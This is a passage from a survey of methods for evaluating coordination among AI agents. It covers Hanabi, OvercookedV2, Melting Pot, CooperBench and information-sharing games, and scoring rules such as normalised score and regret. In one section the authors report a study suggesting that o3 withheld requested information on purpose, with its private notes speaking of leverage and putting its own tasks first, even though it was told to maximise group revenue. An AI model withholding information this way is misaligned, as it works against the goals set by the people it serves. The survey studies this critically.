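*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (30 November 2026), which involved two of the same researchers, reports a much more favourable result. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues gave newer models coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code. In each run, the model had two hours to write a program, play it against itself, study the results and revise it. The model had no access to other runs, the game's source code or the internet, and the wording of the instructions differed between runs. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

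The table shows scores in OvercookedV2, where cooks depend on what others know. Unless noted, the scores are for programs from separate runs.

| Kitchen | Best earlier method | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 112 | 85 | 174 | 191 | 198 |
| Demo cook, wide | 62 | 110 | 162 | 211 | 213 |
| Grounded coordination, simple | 46 | 82 | 129 | 137 | 138 |
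| Grounded coordination, ring | 83 | 105 | 133 | 150 | 152 |
| Test-time protocols, simple | 7 | 8 | 155 | 155 | 161 |
| Test-time protocols, wide | 23 | 4 | 202 | 177 | 214 |

GPT-6 Astra's programs scored almost as well with one another as with copies of themselves in every kitchen except the wide test-time kitchen, one of six, where cooks have to agree on signals during play. Claude Opus 5 had a bigger gap there, scoring 209 with itself and 120 across runs. Programs by different models also worked together, and they scored higher than the best earlier results for pairing separate runs of a single method. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest model in the table, scored almost nothing in the test-time kitchens.

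The programs did well in those kitchens because they could adapt. In one program, written by Claude Fable 5.1, the agent that knows the recipe signals it by placing objects on counters. If the cook leaves the pot empty for 20 steps or starts the wrong dish, the agent tries another arrangement, up to four times in an episode. In another Claude program, the cook weighs 17 possible interpretations of its partner's movements and updates the weights after each delivery.

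Yokai is a cooperative card game in which players look secretly at face-down cards and move them into groups by colour. With nine cards and imperfect memory, earlier methods scored at most 0.3. Pairs of separate GPT-6 Astra runs averaged 6.5, and pairs of Claude Fable 5.1 runs averaged 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in 25 games. The models can therefore play well with copies of themselves, but no mixed pairs took part, so we don't know how well they would play with people. With 16 cards, both models reached 8.0, while the earlier method scored zero.

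### Hanabi with partners from outside

The Hanabi results show most clearly how much the partner matters. As outside partners, Chirra and colleagues used bots trained on records of human games and a scripted bot that follows written conventions popular with human players. Teams that lost all their lives scored zero.

| Agent | With itself | Separate runs | Bots trained on human games | Scripted bot |
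|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with extra randomness | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Trained by off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Trained agent guided by Fable's program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The agents in the first row were trained with a bonus for keeping their choices random, which discourages arbitrary habits. Agents from separate runs played together almost perfectly, yet they scored only 4.4 with the scripted bot. Agreement between runs is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it is weak evidence of how well agents will play with strangers.

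Fable's programs scored lower with each other but far higher with the scripted bot. When the model received the written conventions, its score with that bot rose to 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. This no longer tests coordination with a stranger, because the partners share an agreement. Many human players also agree on conventions before a game, so both tests are useful, but researchers should report which one they ran. In the last row, the researchers combined the two approaches by training an agent through self-play while nudging it towards the moves that Fable's program would make.

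### What the models already knew

Models that had seen these games during training might agree because they remembered the same solutions. Chirra and colleagues asked four models about OvercookedV2 and had another language model mark the answers. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens or describe the challenge each one posed, although its programs beat every earlier method. Both Claude models named all six. None of the four could draw one of the layouts exactly. On Hanabi, the models scored 83 to 89 per cent for recalling the written conventions, but 42 to 75 per cent for applying them to examples.

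A model may draw on material it cannot recall when asked, so these answers are only modest evidence against memorisation. Two new kitchens make a better test, because memory of the published layouts cannot explain the scores there. Programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged 66 in one kitchen and 77 in the other. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 and 80 with copies of themselves, but only 31 and 36 with agents from other runs. General knowledge about cooking games, or similar habits of writing code, could still explain the programs' scores, and both would help more with other language models than with people.

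### Why the two studies differ

The agents in both studies had instructions to do well with independently developed partners, so this instruction cannot explain the contrast. Differences in the models, the tools, the chance to revise, or the games could.

Chirra and colleagues separated some of these. They had three GPT models write programs in a single attempt without tools, as Hayler's code agents did. They compared these with the first program each model submitted when it had tools, and with the final one after revision. Ten games and settings gave 30 comparisons across separate runs. The first program written with tools beat the single attempt in only 8 of them. The revised program beat the first program in all 30, and the single attempt in 25. So feedback and revision helped consistently, but tools alone did not.

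Scores also depended on the model. GPT-6 Astra's single attempts beat the best earlier trained agents in nine of the ten settings. In the simple test-time kitchen, they averaged 119, against 69 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Revision raised Sol's score to 155, but Luna scored 8 after revising.

Neither study isolates the effect of the game, because Chirra and colleagues did not run Cat and Dog, and Hayler and colleagues did not run OvercookedV2 or Yokai. Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol. As a text agent in Cat and Dog, it hardly ever removed the wall. As a coding agent in OvercookedV2, it wrote programs that worked well together. The use of a newer model therefore does not fully explain the different results, but the game, the tools and the type of agent all differed between the two studies.

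The choice of game may well matter. A long cooking game gives partners time to notice and correct a misunderstanding, whereas one wrong guess ends Cat and Dog. Practice against a copy is also a poor guide in Cat and Dog, because an arbitrary convention earns 10 with a copy and the safe choice earns 5. An agent that revised its program to raise its score with a copy would move away from the right answer. Similarly, when Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead in the cooking game, the more capable models scored higher with copies, but the gap between those scores and their scores with other runs grew. Running the newer coding agents on the nine small games, with and without revision, would settle much of this.

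### Melting Pot's held-out groups

An older approach fixes the partners in advance and keeps them out of training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced more than 80 tests of this kind for trained agents. Developers could train their agents in each game world for as long as they liked, but never with the bots used in the test. The score was the average reward of the developers' agents.

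The tests came in three forms:

- **Resident:** the tested agents are in the majority, and a few unfamiliar bots join them.
- **Visitor:** the tested agents are in the minority and have to fit in. In one berry-growing game, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones, and do best to go along with green.
- **Universalisation:** a single tested agent fills every place, which shows what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

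Tests with held-out bots revealed weaknesses that did not show up in training scores. In a stag hunt, some agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in self-play as agents trained for their own reward, but scored closer to random with the bots. They had learned only to cooperate, so partners that defected could exploit them. The universalisation test revealed a different problem in a game about running chemical reactions, where some agents had specialised and relied on others to do the remaining work.

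*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to more than 50 game worlds and 250 tests. The Concordia contest later applied the idea to language-model agents. The trained agents in these experiments are long out of date, but holding out some partners for testing is still useful.

### Which partners are representative

A bot that no agent has met before may not resemble the partners an agent will meet in use. Melting Pot's designers decided how each bot should behave, trained it with rewards for that behaviour, and watched it for 10 to 30 episodes to check that it behaved as intended, so the group covers the behaviours they thought of. Researchers can add variety by changing random starts, training methods or stages of training, but Chirra and colleagues point out that variety does not make a group realistic either. They chose their two Hanabi partners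 for their links to human play, and even then the ranking of agents depended on the partner. Off-belief learning scored slightly higher than Fable with the bots trained on human games, but about a third as much as Fable with the scripted bot.

A partner can also be too capable for the test to work. In one of Melting Pot's cooking tests, an agent that moved at random scored higher than every trained agent. The partner bots could run the kitchen alone, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered. Designers can catch this problem by running a random agent and an idle one with every partner before they test anything else. If either scores well, the partner is completing the task alone, and the test needs a partner that cannot finish without help.

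The choice of partners should depend first on where the agent will be used. An agent meant to work with other companies' agents needs to be tested with agents from several developers, with different prompts and software. One meant to work with people needs to be tested with people from the groups it will serve, or at least with bots trained on their play. Some partners should stay unpublished, since developers can tune an agent to any bot they can download.

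## Separating failures of coordination from other failures

Even with well-chosen partners, a team may score low because the agents lack the skill for the task, hold back information, misunderstand each other or run out of steps. The score alone does not distinguish these causes, and each needs a different remedy. Researchers separate them by changing one condition at a time, usually starting by comparing the team with a single agent.

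### The solo baseline

The solo baseline is the score of one agent that does the whole task alone with all the information. If a team of agents running the same model fails and the solo agent fails too, the task may be too hard for the model. If only the team fails, the cause is probably dividing the work or working together. The comparison is fair only if the team and the solo agent have the same workload, information and computing budget.

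An experiment by Anthropic illustrates the problem with workload. A team of 45 agents sharing a forum searched 15 software projects for security flaws. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text a model produces. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The team therefore found 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the separate agents found 3.2. This threefold difference can't be attributed to teamwork alone, because the separate agents were told to search only the core code and about half of the team's finds were elsewhere. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at a comparable rate per token.

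Facts scattered over several documents are also harder to use, even for one agent. A designer can measure this effect by running the solo agent twice, once with all the information in one place and once with it split into the pieces that the team members would hold. The difference between the two scores shows how much performance drops when an agent has to combine the pieces, even without partners.

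A team can also outperform a single agent because it uses more computing. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents built and repaired software, and were scored on how many groups of related tests they passed completely. A single agent passed 8 per cent of the groups using 3.4 million tokens per run, and a team of eight passed 16 per cent using 45 million. From these two results alone, we can't tell whether the improvement came from the team or from the thirteenfold increase in tokens. But a second team of eight, in which a fixed formula chose most of the agents' next actions, passed 14 per cent using only 4.3 million tokens, so most of the gain did not require 45 million.

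Teams also spend steps on messages, so a step limit that is enough for one agent may cut off a team that would otherwise have finished. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for simulated robots, bases each task's limit on runs known to succeed. It counts running out of steps as failure but analyses those cases separately.

### When the numbers alone lower the score

If two agents each have an independent 70 per cent chance of finishing their half of a task, both will finish 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), even if their work never conflicts. A researcher who compared this 49 per cent with the 70 per cent that one agent achieves on one half would wrongly attribute the difference to a failure of coordination.

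Giving the solo agent both halves removes much of this problem, because it also has to succeed twice. But its two successes may be correlated, since understanding the program for the first half helps with the second. In the extreme case, it gets both halves right or both wrong, and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Two separate agents do not share that understanding, so they may still succeed only 49 per cent of the time.

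Designers can measure this by testing each agent alone on its half of the task. If the success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, a pair whose work neither helps nor conflicts should score *p*₁*p*₂. Designers should compute this product for each task and then average, because both agents do better on easy tasks. Suppose a solo agent completes 60 per cent of the tasks, the product averages 49 per cent and the pair completes 35 per cent. Of the 25-point gap between the solo agent and the pair, 11 points come from splitting the work and 14 from what happens when the agents work together.

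### Free sharing among ten agents

Another method keeps the team together and automates part of its work. Yadav and colleagues used it in the information-sharing game from the first section, where o3 performed so poorly.

Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with a different set. Every agent always has two tasks, each of which needs four randomly chosen pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes. A public directory lists who holds what. Sending is free, and the sender keeps its copy. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, so helping others doesn't change an agent's own revenue. But each agent's instructions are to maximise the revenue of the whole group, so it should send what others ask for.

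For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that requests every missing piece, sends whatever others request and submits each task as soon as it can. An agent asks in one round and submits in the next, so ten agents finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in all. The program averaged 204 because copies of pieces spread, so some agents already held ones they needed.

The researchers call 204 the score for perfect play. It is a useful reference for comparing models, but a higher score is possible because the rules allow agents to send pieces that nobody has requested. If all ten agents sent everything to everyone in the first round, they could each submit two tasks per round for the remaining 19 rounds, for a total of 10 × 2 × 19 = 380.

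The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time:

- **Automatic requests:** the software asks the listed holders for every missing piece. The agents still decide whether to send and when to submit, so a low score should point to a failure to share.
- **Automatic replies:** the software truthfully answers every request. The agents still decide what to ask for and when to submit, so a low score points to poor execution.

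The table gives output as a percentage of the 204-task reference, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the share of tasks that agents submitted once they held all four pieces.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Ready tasks submitted, with automatic requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 96.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 93.4 |
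| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 92.7 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 55.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost matched the reference when the software made the requests, so it shared reliably. o3 came close only when the software answered requests for it. Automating its own requests did not help, which suggests that its problem was responding to requests. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had fairly similar scores in normal play but opposite weaknesses, since GPT-5-mini did well when it did not have to share and Flash did well when it did not have to ask.

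The test with automatic requests does not isolate sharing perfectly. Automating requests should only help, yet o3-mini fell from 50 to 17 per cent and GPT-5-mini from 39 to 19. The large number of requests may have crowded out other work. o3 also submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks it was ready to submit, compared with all of them when replies were automatic. Its score of 15.2 per cent therefore reflects poor execution as well as poor sharing. Automating submission too would better separate the two.

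With automatic requests, o3 answered about 62 per cent of the requests it received. If an agent lacks all four pieces and each arrives independently with probability 0.62, all four arrive 15 per cent of the time. The missing pieces can still arrive in later rounds, but even moderate withholding can delay most tasks.

An agent may withhold a piece without intending to. Yadav and colleagues argue that some models did so deliberately, because 39 per cent of o3's private notes contained phrases about leverage, bargaining or putting its own tasks first, while the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained none. A $1,000 bonus for each piece sent raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, while spelling out the best routine raised it to 63. These results are consistent with o3 treating information as something to trade. But a model's written reasoning may not drive its actions, and an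 agent may also fail to reply because of delay, overload or a badly formatted message. The bonus could have worked partly by drawing attention to sending. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is better evidence for the method than for how current models behave.

### Two programmers and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the solo baseline to programming. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code and add one feature each. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and there is a version of the code with both that passes all the tests. But in 77 per cent of tasks, the researchers' own solutions to the two features clash when combined, so the agents need to coordinate their plans. They work on separate copies and can exchange messages at any time. The benchmark then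 merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial clashes, and runs the tests for both features. In the solo version, one agent adds both features.

The table converts the published counts into percentages of the 652 tasks.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Gap in points | Share of solo success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 28 | 20 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 26 | 21 | 45% |
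| MiniMax-M2 | 36 | 14 | 22 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22 | 13 | 8 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 | 5 | 2 | 27% |
| All five | 32 | 17 | 15 | 46% |

The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 30 per cent, while its introduction gives around 50 per cent for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference in models does not fully explain the gap. The counts give 42 and 45 per cent for those two models, which the introduction rounds up, and 46 per cent for all five models together. A calculation in the appendix that adjusts for difficulty gives 41 per cent, still well above the abstract's figure. The safest summary is that pairs lost a little under half of what one agent could do, which matches the "nearly half" in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026).

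Some of that loss may arise because the agents' individual chances of success multiply. The published comparison can't rule this out, since it has no version in which each agent builds one feature without a partner. A smaller experiment on 46 tasks suggests how large the effect could be. Success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 with three and 30.0 with four. If each agent brought its own feature and succeeded independently, the two-agent figure would mean that each succeeded 83 per cent of the time. All three agents would then succeed 57 per cent of the time, and all four 47 per cent. Multiplication would thus explain somewhat more than half of the fall, although 46 tasks are too few for a precise split.

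The same arithmetic may help explain why the gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. If a solo agent succeeds with probability *s* and the pair with probability *s*², the gap *s* − *s*² is greatest when *s* is one half, even without any conflict. Khatua and colleagues suggest a different reason, that agents struggle to balance programming with coordinating on these tasks.

The messages provide better evidence of misunderstanding. Allowing agents to communicate reduced clashes between their edits but did not raise their success rate, which averaged 17.1 per cent with messages and 17.6 per cent without. In one failed task, two agents used ten messages to agree which lines of a function each would edit, but they never settled the default value of a new setting, and one reported the wrong value. The researchers read 50 failed runs and most often attributed the failure to an agent ignoring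 what its partner had said it was doing.

### Newer models and better-organised teams

The gap has since narrowed. In a rerun that CooperBench (2026) posted in May, a single agent solved 56 per cent of the tasks, while pairs that shared a code repository solved 51 per cent. Teams with a leader, a shared task list and a common notepad solved 61 per cent. The original pairs could not see each other's code, so better models may not be the only reason for the change. Pairs in the rerun were barely faster than the single agent, with a median time of 3 minutes 26 seconds against 3 minutes 50.

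Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as broken. If nobody can pass a broken task, including it lowers the solo and paired scores in the same proportion. Pairs still lose the same share of the solo score, but the gap in percentage points looks smaller than it should. Du and colleagues' system turns the agents' agreed working rules into checks that the software enforces. Pairs using it solved 79 per cent of the remaining 469 tasks.

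A smaller comparison used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. Of 47 tasks, one agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using the new system solved 28. The lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but it shows that working in pairs did not reduce the model's success under the new system, whereas it halved it under the ordinary one.

In other tests, whether a team helps depends on how well the model does alone. Kim and colleagues compared 13 models on TeamBench, their test with fixed roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from the team and GPT-5.4 gained 15.6. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.7, gained only 2.2, and Gemma 4 31B lost 5.6. *MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, also found that weak and middling models gained most from an optional second agent. Weaker models have more room to improve, but luck can produce the same pattern,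 because a model whose solo runs happened to go badly will seem to benefit from a team.

Scoring the process separately from the result also helps. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) records whether a team of coding agents completed the required workflow and, separately, whether it solved the problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol completed the workflow in 78.4 per cent of runs but solved the problem in 35.2 per cent. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 47.2 and 20.8 per cent. On code-review tasks, all three leading models completed the workflow at least 96 per cent of the time but solved only 24 to 62 per cent of the problems. Skipped steps cannot explain most of those failures, but weak programming or unhelpful reviews could. A solo baseline on the same problems would help to tell which.

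A process may also run smoothly because agents are avoiding one another. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes into the shared program but mostly kept to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 agents both worked on one another's files and merged most of their changes.

### Half a map each

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, used mazes to separate the difficulty of combining information from the difficulty of working with a partner. They tested 32 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on mazes of six by six squares. Each model played under three conditions, 100 times each:

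- one agent with the full map
- one agent with two incomplete maps that together show the whole maze
- two copies of the model with one incomplete map each, which had to agree on every move

The score is (*a* − *b*)/*a*, where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance still to go at the end. If the shortest route is eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75.

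Half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did clearly worse with two incomplete maps, so part of their difficulty was combining information. Almost all of them did worse again with a partner. In one failed game, two copies of Grok 3 gave positions as pairs of numbers, but one put the row first and the other the column. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) read the same either way, so nothing alerted them to the mismatch.

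The solo agent had some advantages besides having no partner. It planned a whole route and could review it before submitting, while each move the pair agreed on was final. Some of the gap may come from this difference in rules.

Experiments with mixed pairs avoid this problem because every pair played by the same rules. o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation but 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did, with the same information and turn limit. o3 tended to open by setting out its map and a system of coordinates, but when it spoke second, it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the score of two weak agents that then played on without o3. At least part of the gap therefore came from how the agents set up a common language, not from their skill at mazes.

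### Facts that only one member knows

A hidden-profile test gives a group enough information to choose correctly but divides it so that each member's share favours the wrong choice. Suppose four agents all know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each also knows a different point in favour of candidate B. If all the points matter equally, each agent alone would prefer A, but B is the better choice because the group has four points for B and three for A. The agents can work this out only if they share what they know.

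Anthropic gave groups of four agents choices of this kind about hiring, investment and property. The agents discussed the options and then voted, in 400 episodes per model. A majority voted for the better option about 85 per cent of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5, and 17 to 36 per cent of the time in groups of the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, so an inability to weigh the evidence does not explain the groups' failures.

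If four voters each tossed a coin, the better option would get at least three votes 31 per cent of the time. Most of the models did little better than chance, and some did worse, as one would expect if the shared facts led them towards the wrong option.

The result does not show why the discussion failed. An agent may have kept its fact to itself, or mentioned it and then gone along with the group, or the others may have discounted it. A designer could find out by having the software post every private fact to the group before the discussion, much like the automatic replies in Yadav's experiment. If accuracy then rose to the solo level, the agents had not been sharing their facts, but if it stayed low, they had the facts and did not act on them.

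## Turning one game into a score

A scoring rule turns a record of play into a number. It should give more points for better coordination and for nothing else, using only facts that the game's software records. Suppose two robots have to carry a table to a marked spot. The score depends on their joint work if they earn points only when the table arrives and both held it all the way, which a simulator can check at every step. A rule that gives points for each attempt to lift the table rewards robots for being busy, and one that gives points whenever the table arrives would also reward a strong robot for dragging it there alone.

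### Normalised score and regret

Raw scores are hard to compare because each game has its own scale. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) gives reference scores for several team games. In Tag, where agents chase a runner, random play averages −0.57 and expert play 36.12. In Spread, where agents cover a set of landmarks, the figures are −79.14 and −28.46. The normalised score places a team's raw score *R* between a floor *F* and a ceiling *C*:

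*s* = (*R* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

On a scale where random play scores 0 and expert play scores 1, a team with 20 points in Tag gets 20.57 / 36.69 = 0.56. A team with −40 points in Spread gets 39.14 / 50.68 = 0.77, so it did better than the Tag team despite its negative score.

Regret is the amount by which a team falls short of the ceiling, *C* − *R*. It is in the game's own points and does not depend on the floor. Dividing it by *C* − *F* gives 1 − *s*. (Researchers can also calculate one player's regret against what it could have earned by acting differently, and use that as a sign of collusion.)

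The Cat and Dog game shows how much the floor matters. As before, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, removing the wall costs 5, and bailing out earns 1 on Alice's turn or 0.5 on Bob's. The ceiling is 10, which players earn if they share a convention for the light. There are three plausible floors:

- **Random policy.** Bob's random replies to a light average (10 − 10 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.17. If the same replies are open to him once the wall is gone, that branch averages −4.83. Alice's four moves therefore average (1 − 4.83 + 0.17 + 0.17) / 4, or about −0.87.
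- **Naive policy.** Each player assumes that the other shares its convention. If that is true half the time, they average 0.
- **Safe fallback.** Alice always removes the wall, which earns 5.

The table scores three kinds of pair against each floor.

| Pair | Raw score | Regret | Random floor | Naive floor | Safe floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals, and conventions match 80% of the time | 6 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
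| Always removes the wall | 5 | 5 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Signals, and conventions match 68% of the time | 3.6 | 6.4 | 0.41 | 0.36 | −0.28 |

Changing the floor never reorders the pairs within one game, but it changes what their scores mean. The third pair seems to have covered much of the distance from random play to the ceiling, yet its score is negative when the floor is the safe fallback, because it would have done better not to rely on a convention. A random floor is enough to show that agents can play the game, but to show that they gain from coordinating, a designer needs to use the best policy that doesn't coordinate as the floor.

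### Floors and ceilings in practice

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) uses a team of random players as the floor, but some researchers choose a stricter one. The standard floor for Procgen, a set of single-player video games, is an agent trained without seeing the screen, much like the blind agents used to check whether a game requires coordination. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) found that random play usually scores below zero when the blind agent's score is set to zero. In CoinRun, one of the games, the blind agent earns 5 points out of 10 and random play earns about 3.3, so the blind agent would score about 0.25 if random play were the floor.

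Extreme episodes make poor reference points. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the bottom of its scale for some simulated robots at the worst single episode in its weakest data, and the top at the best single episode by an expert, so even the expert scores below 1 on average.

Ceilings are often harder to establish than floors, because few games have a known best policy. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) labels each ceiling exact if there is a proof or a perfect solver, partial if only some value has been proved, and estimated otherwise. *Co-Design Gym* (2026) uses the theoretical maximum, which makes some of its scores conservative. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) uses programs built to solve each task, which are near-optimal in most cases. In some of its tasks, scripted agents wander unpredictably, so no fixed plan is best every time and an agent can score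 above 1. A better plan could also beat the 204-task reference in the information-sharing game.

The survival game ALEM shows how a weak reference can mislead. Tessera and colleagues ran a scripted team that could see the whole game, and they call it a reference point, not an upper bound. On Easy, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 18.1 per cent of the maximum and the script earned 31.1 per cent. On Hard, Gemini earned 15.4 per cent and the script 11.4 per cent. If 1 meant matching the script and 0 meant earning nothing, Gemini's score would rise from 0.58 on Easy to 1.35 on Hard, although its play got worse, because the script's result fell further.

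The ceiling should also depend on who the partners are. In Cat and Dog, copies with a shared convention can earn 10, but strangers who don't know each other's conventions can't average more than 5. Strangers who always remove the wall reach that maximum, yet with a random floor they score only 0.54 if the ceiling is 10, compared with 1 if the ceiling is 5.

### A listener with one lying source

Anthropic used a naive floor in a test of whether agents notice that a source is unreliable. In each episode, a listener that cannot see the world makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a set rate about facts that matter to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might lie, but the scouts' information partly overlaps, so false reports eventually contradict honest ones.

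The lower reference is a policy that trusts every scout and averages all the reports. The upper reference is a policy that ignores the liar's reports once two other scouts have contradicted them. A careful listener could do the same, so this is a fairer upper reference than a policy that knows who the liar is from the start, which no listener could know. When the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between the two policies.

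Suppose that at some rate of lying the trusting policy is right 60 per cent of the time and the policy that finds the liar is right 90 per cent of the time. An agent that is right 85 per cent of the time then scores 0.83, and one that is right 62 per cent of the time scores 0.07. If the floor were a coin toss between two routes instead of the trusting policy, the second agent would score 0.30, even though it is barely less gullible than a policy that believes everything.

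The normalised score becomes unreliable when the scout hardly ever lies, because trusting everyone then works almost as well as finding the liar. If trusting everyone is right 88 per cent of the time and finding the liar is right 90 per cent of the time, one extra percentage point of accuracy raises the score by 0.5. With only 10 to 15 decisions in an episode, luck alone could produce that change unless the designer averages over a great many episodes. Reporting raw accuracy is safer when the floor and ceiling are this close.

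### Who gets the credit

Designers also must decide whether agents earn points as a team or separately, and how many of them must succeed. Suppose a game has ten achievements and three agents. In team 1, one agent reaches all ten and the other two do nothing. In team 2, all three agents reach the same four.

| Rule | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count an achievement if any member reaches it | 10 | 4 |
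| Average the members' own totals | 3.3 | 4 |
| Count an achievement only if every member reaches it | 0 | 4 |

The first rule suits a team that needs a job done once, but a team can score well under it even if two members are idle. The last rule makes idleness visible in the score but penalises a sensible division of labour. ALEM scores teams by the first rule, but its trained agents learn from individual rewards by default, and only the agents that take part in a joint task get its bonus. An agent can therefore gain by repeating something a teammate has already done, even though the team's score stays the same.

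When only some of the players are under test, the designer has to decide whose points to count. For Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues chose the tested agents' average reward, because the total for all players is always zero in games where one player's gain is another's loss. They suggest also recording the other players' average reward, since the tested agents may do well at those players' expense. *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains that in a contest based on Melting Pot, a score above 1 meant that agents beat the best baseline, and a score below 0 meant that they did worse than the worst baseline.

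### Penalties and the price of messages

A penalty for failed attempts discourages guessing, but a large one can make never trying the best strategy. For example, two agents play a game of 20 rounds. In each round they can either wait, which earns 1 point between them, or attempt a joint move, which earns 10 points if their actions fit and loses *L* points if they clash. Their actions fit half the time until their first success, after which they know what to do and always succeed.

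Agents that keep trying fail once on average before they succeed, so they earn about 19 × 10 − *L*, or 190 − *L*. Agents that always wait earn 20. If *L* is 10, agents that keep trying average 180. If *L* is 200, they average −10, and agents that give up after one failure average 9.5. Both are less than 20, so the highest-scoring team waits in every round and never coordinates. The same is true whenever *L* exceeds 179.

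A designer can find this fault before testing any models by calculating the score of a team that always waits. If no realistic team could beat that score, the penalty is too high. Having no penalty causes the opposite problem, since agents can keep guessing until they succeed. In ALEM's handover tasks, agents lose only time when a handover fails, because an agent that starts a task gets its materials back if nobody finishes it. Whatever the penalty, reporting how often agents attempted a joint move and how often it worked helps readers tell cautious teams from clumsy ones.

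The penalty for sending messages has a similar effect. Removing the wall in Cat and Dog is in effect a message that Bob can't misunderstand. If the penalty for removing it is *k* points, the team scores 10 − *k*. Signalling with the light scores 20*q* − 10 on average, where *q* is the chance that the players' conventions match. Removing the wall is therefore better when *q* is below 1 − *k*/20. If the penalty is 1 point, Alice should remove the wall unless she is at least 95 per cent sure of Bob's convention. If it is 8 points, she should rely on the light once she is 60 per cent sure. A low penalty mostly tests whether agents bother to communicate, and a high one tests how well they guess without communicating. If there is no penalty, the score doesn't show how many messages a team used, so the designer should report the number separately.

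### Which outcome is best

When agents share one reward, the best outcome is the one with the most points. When their interests partly conflict, the designer has to choose a target. Three common rules are to maximise the total payoff, the product of the payoffs, or the payoff of the worst-off player. They can all disagree:

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total | Product | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
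| X | 12 | 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

The total ignores how the players divide the gains. It also depends on the units. Tripling all of B's payoffs doesn't change what B prefers, but it makes Z the outcome with the highest total. Y still has the higher product, but that depends on the baseline the designer chooses. If B could get 3 points without A's help and only gains above that count, the products for Y and Z are 7 × 1 = 7 and 5 × 2 = 10, so Z has the higher product. The worst-off rule would pick Z even if A had to give up a great deal to improve B's payoff slightly.

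### GT-HarmBench

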